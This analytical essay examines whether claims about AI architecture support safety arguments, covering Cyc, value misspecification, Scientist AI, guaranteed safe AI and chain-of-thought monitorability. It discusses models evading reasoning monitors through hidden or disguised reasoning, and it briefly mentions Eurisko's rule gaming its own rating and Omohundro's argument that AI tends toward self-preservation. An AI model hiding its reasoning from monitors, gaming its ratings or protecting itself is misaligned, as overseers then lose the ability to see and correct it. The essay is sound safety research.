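In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson (2008) defended Lenat's view that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that architecture was overrated. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in it with a meaningless token and seeing what the program could still do. He said the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would be left with perhaps some counting and simple logic. He added that he would not fear Cyc, even with a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon, as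 long as it kept its architecture. Hanson objected that people could not hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words with random tokens.

Two of the risk arguments depended on claims about architecture. Hanson reasoned that if architecture is overrated, a sudden takeoff caused by a new architecture is less likely. His premise was half right. Early systems did lack knowledge, but later systems gained it through a change of method and far more computing power. He also expected programs that could use Cyc's contents to arrive well before programs that could use ordinary writing, and the opposite happened. Yudkowsky did not fear Cyc, even on a computer the size of the moon, and he based this safety claim entirely on its architecture. Nothing has contradicted the claim, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

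Yudkowsky and Hanson did not mention Cyc or neural networks in their main arguments about growth. Yudkowsky argued that once AI systems design better AI systems, the output feeds back into the process that produced it. He compared this to reinvesting the payments from a bond. At 5% interest, $100 grows to $350 over 50 years if the payments are only collected, and to about $1,150 if they are reinvested. Hanson answered that many business plans predict explosive growth and few achieve it, and that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Neither argument depends on a view of neural networks. Yudkowsky's poor forecast about networks is a reason to trust him less about which designs will work, but it doesn't refute his argument about feedback.

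### Understanding values and being guided by them

A later dispute concerned whether language models had refuted some of the old warnings. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) addressed Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The dispute is hard to follow without distinguishing between specifying human values, understanding them and caring about them. Developers specify human values if they produce something usable, such as a computer function, that rates outcomes roughly as a person would. An AI understands human values if it can predict those ratings. It cares about human values if those values guide what it does.

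Barnett argued that MIRI had treated specification as a hard problem in its own right. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie hurls her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and he called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. But GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers about which outcomes were good. Barnett concluded that developers could soon use such answers as a rating function, and that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before. He did not claim that MIRI had predicted AI would fail to understand human values, and he agreed that a rating function would not make an AI care about those values.

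The MIRI researchers replied that they had always meant getting values into an AI's preferences, not into its predictions. The record supports them, since Soares had written in an earlier paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. One critic of Barnett compared consulting GPT-4 to writing a short program that phones a random person and asks what is good. Such a program is easy to write but does not solve alignment. Barnett's defenders thought the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that consults it.

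Some of the disagreement was about what "values" means. Barnett meant the judgements that ordinary people give when asked. Yudkowsky has often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which nobody can simply look up. GPT-4 is good evidence that AI can supply ordinary judgements, but much weaker evidence that it can supply the idealised ones.

MIRI got the order of events wrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people in general science. The order matters because, while a system understands language but cannot yet outwit its developers, they can use it to rate and explain the behaviour of other systems.

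The warning that understanding values is not the same as being guided by them still holds, since a swindler may understand honesty perfectly well. GPT-4's good behaviour was observed in a capability test, which could not show what produced it. Understanding may still help. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI which grasps "honesty" early in its development is more likely to end up with motives built around that concept, though nothing guarantees it. Natural selection could not have given early humans the explicit goal of spreading their genes, because they had no such concept. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes a similar, earlier doubt. Engineers already trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters without being able to specify either skill precisely, so Garfinkel asked why human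 preferences should be different.

A year after his essay, Barnett restated its main point more clearly. Around 2015, he wrote, many people expected designers to give an AI a goal, perhaps written in code, which it would then pursue literally. Soares's talk had presented such an AI as two connected parts, an objective and a process that searches for whatever scores highest on it. Language models have no separate part that holds such an objective, so warnings about badly written goals fit them poorly. Those warnings still apply very well to other designs, including one that its inventor recommends as safer.

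### Six current arguments

People now give at least six arguments for safety that depend on claims about architecture.

| Argument | Premise about architecture | Type of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | This design cannot support a dangerous ability | Necessity: the ability requires something the design lacks | A system of this design that has the ability under any realistic settings |
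| Objective-driven AI | The system can act only on plans that pass fixed safety costs | Sufficiency | Serious harm from a plan that passed |
| Scientist AI | A system that only explains and predicts will have no goals | Sufficiency | Goal-seeking in a system trained this way |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A separate verifier can check actions against a model of the world | Sufficiency, if the model and the definition of harm are right | Serious harm from an action with a valid proof |
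| Symbolic AI | People can read every part, and so can foresee what it will do | Sufficiency | Serious harm that careful readers failed to foresee |
| Readable reasoning | A model must write out hard reasoning where people can read it | Necessity | Hard reasoning that leaves no readable trace |

**Inability.** A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind argues that the system is too weak to do serious harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the usual steps:

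1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways in which the AI or its users could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The team designs easier tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the harmful plans.
3. The AI fails these tasks even after extra training on them.
4. The extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the AI has.
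5. The AI will go on failing for as long as the developer uses it, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at thinking of harmful plans, compared with the AI and its users.

None of these steps mentions architecture. People appeal to it when the tests leave a gap, most often at the fifth step, where they have to explain why a failure will last. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an "intrinsic" argument, and its example is a system that cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. Testers can try only some modifications, so a claim about all of them needs a theory of what the design can never do. The same category includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model may still be able to fulfill them, and further training could remove the refusal.

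The fourth step is also difficult. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of a model that can solve physics problems by exact mathematics or by simulation. If the extra training demonstrates only the mathematics, the test may miss a model that is much better at simulation. The paper also warns that a change of architecture can break the trend testers use to predict the next model's abilities, and recommends extra tests when this happens. Even if testers correctly find that a model cannot devise a deceptive plan, a risk remains, because someone could train the model to carry one out.

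*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on the argument that a system lacks the ability to cause serious harm, but that later ones would not, because improving systems would eventually cross the capability thresholds. That is a sensible view, and the poor record of claims about what networks could never do supports it.

LeCun presents his architecture, objective-driven AI, as safer and more capable than a language model. A language model produces one token at a time, and training can only make bad outputs less likely. His design would search for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Engineers would fix some of the costs as guardrails, and no user's prompt could remove them.

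LeCun has also argued that language models cannot be made reliable. If every token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

The argument that a language model's errors compound implies that, with a one in a thousand chance of error per token, a 10,000-token answer has about a 0.005% chance of being correct. But models now often reach the right answer after reasoning at that length, because they notice and correct their mistakes. The argument is therefore wrong about reliability, though that does not show that language models are easy to control.

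His own guardrails depend on learned concepts. A kitchen robot might have a fixed, very high cost for swinging a knife near a person. The cost module receives only the world model's summary of the scene, so "person" in the rule means whatever the network has learned to represent as a person. If the summary leaves out a child behind a curtain, the module will assign a low cost to a dangerous plan. Searching for the lowest-cost plan makes this worse, since it favours plans whose cost the system underestimates. The *Fantasia* problem therefore also arises in a design with a separate place for the objective.

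LeCun expects engineers to improve guardrails gradually, the way they made jet engines safer. That may work for accidents that are small and frequent enough to learn from. Nobody has built the complete architecture, so his claim that it would be safe is still unsettled.

Yoshua Bengio, a neural network pioneer, and his colleagues proposed in February 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system with no goals. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The system could help with research, or check the actions that another AI proposes and block any that are too likely to cause harm.

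To estimate the risk of an action, the system would average over its theories instead of relying on its favourite:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a system assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three theories, under which an action's risk of harm is 0.1%, 1% and 50% respectively. The probability-weighted average risk is about 5.4%. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and might allow the action.

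This is a good reason to expect caution, provided the right theories are among those the system considers. It is harder to show that training on explanation and prediction will not produce goals. Networks have learned to represent board positions and other variables that nobody built in, so a designer can't rule out goals just by leaving them out of the design. Users could also supply the goals. Someone could ask the system which of a hundred actions would be most likely to make them rich, take that action, and ask again. A short program could automate these steps, and together the program and the system would act as an agent. Bengio and his colleagues recognise this danger. Because of it, the safety argument depends on controlling how people use the system as well as on its design. It is not yet known whether such a system would remain free of goals at high levels of ability.

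*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio, describes a different approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will stay within the specification. These three parts have to be understandable, but the AI itself does not and can be any kind of network.

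The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. Suppose that the proof limits the risk of a disaster to one in a million according to the model, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The total risk could then be as high as about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Writing proofs has become much less of an obstacle since 2024. AI agents have produced computer-checked proofs of some of the hardest theorems in mathematics, and people can use a verifier to check a proof without having to trust whoever wrote it. The other two parts, the world model and the safety specification, raise Lenat's problem of putting everyday concepts into exact form. For a power grid, engineers already have good equations and clear limits on voltage and load. A household robot would need a formal definition of harming someone, which is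 much harder to write. The approach is therefore most convincing for narrow systems, and whether it can extend to general-purpose AI is still undecided.

**Symbolic AI.** Some people prefer symbolic systems because anyone can inspect them. Case and Danger say that humans can read all the reasoning of their symbolic puzzle-solver, AlexNot, and can fully interpret and verify its models of the world. This is true of a program that recolours a grid, and it's an advantage over a network with billions of connection strengths.

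Readable systems can still behave in unwanted ways. Lenat's Eurisko program rated its own rules partly by whether they had contributed to valuable discoveries. One rule gained a high rating by adding its name to the list of contributors whenever another rule discovered something useful. The symbolic design did not prevent this, but it let Lenat find the cause by reading the rule.

Reading a symbolic system's rules gets harder as the system grows. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 34 working years to read the 24.5 million rules that Cyc had in 2017, and would still have to work out how the rules interact. Yudkowsky's renaming test suggests that symbol names can also mislead inspectors. A reader who sees a symbol called PERSON will tend to assume that the program treats people as people, although the name makes no difference to the program. The claim that people can check a symbolic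 system by reading it is right for small programs, but it is untested for systems capable enough to be dangerous, because nobody has built a symbolic system like that.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues argued that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer has to use its written reasoning as working memory. They said this gives people, or another AI, a fragile opportunity to read the reasoning and notice a harmful plan. Their argument rests on the fact that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If it has 100 layers, it can perform at most about 100 steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. When it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, each token allows another pass, so 1,000 tokens allow up to about 100,000 steps.

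*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* distinguishes scheming reasoning that a monitor can easily recognise from reasoning whose meaning is disguised and reasoning that never appears in the output. The argument from architecture is meant to rule out unseen reasoning for difficult plans. It does not rule out disguised reasoning, and a model's explanation can be inaccurate even when no scheming is involved, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added two numbers.

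The limit on sequential steps is real, but we can't infer from it which tasks exceed the limit, and those tasks can change as models learn to do more in each pass. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Developers could also remove the limit by building models that pass vectors instead of words from one step to the next.

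The premise that models need visible reasoning to solve hard problems no longer holds in every case. Some problems may still need more steps than a model can take silently, and monitoring remains useful for those. The institute also says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Minsky and Papert had made much the same mistake by drawing too broad a conclusion from a correct theorem about perceptrons.

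### A safety case written in March 2026

Such a premise can quickly become outdated. Suppose that on March 25, 2026, a developer writes a safety case for an AI agent that will manage the company's computer systems for a year with little supervision. The developer plans to replace the agent's model whenever a better one comes out. In the safety case, the developer argues that the agent could not do serious damage by itself, because it would first have to work out, without instructions, how unfamiliar systems behave, and AI is very bad at this.

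The evidence comes from ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published the same day, which reported that leading AI models scored 0.26% and people scored 100% on games without instructions. The test seems a reasonable choice, since ARC Prize has said the games make the same demands on an agent as real tasks do. The developer also gives an architectural reason to expect the failure to last: language models, it says, only reuse patterns from their training. The safety case will lapse if any leading model scores above 10%.

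The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the official record was still 7.8% in July. Then, on July 24, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced a score of 30.2%. The premise had lasted 121 days, a third of the planned year. ARC Prize had time to test the model at only one reasoning setting, so the score may have been too low.

Five days later OpenAI showed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had held the old record, did almost three times as well on the public games with two settings changed. The premise may therefore have been false before anyone noticed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet says that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but he accepts this if the companies report the settings and costs. Unlike a contest, which needs equal conditions, a safety case needs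 the highest score that any realistic settings would produce. By September, GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score had also refuted the architectural reason.

None of this shows that the agent had become dangerous. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. If the developer had kept the March model and software, the agent might still have been as limited as the safety case claimed. But with each new model, the developer would have been relying on a claim that the evidence no longer supported.

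One doubtful step can make an argument weak even when every other step is probably true. Suppose each of the six steps of an inability argument independently has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the chance that the AI will go on failing, which is one of the six steps, is only 50%, the chance that all six are true falls to about 39%. Even if the steps aren't independent, this chance can't be higher than that of the least likely step. These figures are the chance that the argument is sound. The chance that the agent is safe may be higher, because an agent may do no harm even if the argument for its safety fails.

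A second safeguard helps, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose the developer also has a monitor that catches 90% of harmful plans. The inability argument fails in 61% of cases, so if the two fail independently, both fail in about 6%. But if the monitor relies on written reasoning, the progress that lets a model master unfamiliar systems may also let it write down less of its reasoning. If the monitor catches only half the plans in the cases where the inability argument fails, both fail in about 31%.

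### Does the record apply to safety arguments?

People have often been wrong about which architectures would acquire concepts, but there are good objections to concluding that safety arguments based on architecture are equally unreliable.

A forecaster has to guess what every future design will be able to do, while an engineer only has to know about one design, and can choose it. An engineer can make sure that a particular bridge will hold without predicting the history of transport. Some claims about what is impossible are also very reliable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion machines.

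The objection is right about properties that engineers build directly. Designers don't need a theory of concepts to know that a program has no way to send data out of a sealed computer. The objection is much weaker for properties that depend on training. Developers build the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, but still have to investigate afterwards what the experts do. An engineer who promises that a trained system will have no goals, or will need to write out its reasoning, is predicting what it will learn, and predictions of that kind have gone badly.

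Mathematical results about exactly defined designs have held up well, including Minsky and Papert's results and Marcus's result about standard training. Errors usually came from applying a result beyond the design it covered or overlooking an assumption. Armstrong and colleagues discuss the philosopher John Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that machines could not match the human mind. His argument assumes that a real program behaves like a perfect logical reasoner. They also discuss the theorem that no system can be the best at every possible problem, which is true but does not prevent a machine from beating people at every problem people ever face. A safety argument that starts from a theorem needs to be checked for the same errors.

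The sample of past predictions is also small. If 9 out of 12 predictions about concepts had failed, and the 12 were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate would be 43% to 95%. Several of the predictions might come from the same people or repeat the same idea, so the 12 might carry only as much information as four independent ones. With three failures out of four, the interval would be 19% to 99%. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Disappointment in the Future*, which listed some of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, Hanson wrote that scoring forecasts properly requires the probability the forecaster gave to each one and somebody else's forecasts for comparison. Hardly any of the predictions about concepts come with either.

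The record of past predictions is therefore useful in a safety case only as a list of mistakes that a reviewer can look for, such as treating a test failure as a permanent limit, and one clear example is enough for that purpose.

Another objection is that architecture may matter more for safety than for ability, so it could be important for safety even if it doesn't matter for ability. Many different designs can produce the same ability, which is why so many predictions were scored "right outcome by another route". A user may not care whether a model reasons in words or in vectors, but the difference matters a great deal to someone trying to monitor it.

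Architecture does matter for safety, which is a good reason to study designs such as Scientist AI. But its effects can be hard to predict, and a false belief about them does more damage when more depends on it. A dangerous ability is still dangerous if it develops in a way nobody expected, so a safety argument that rules out one route to it also has to address the others.

The inference from these predictions to a safety argument is weakest when the argument barely depends on architecture. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because these help with most goals. Armstrong and colleagues judged this much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Whether they are right depends on what goals AI systems have and how they pursue them. The failure of Cyc and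 the success of transformers on "jump twice" are hardly evidence about either.
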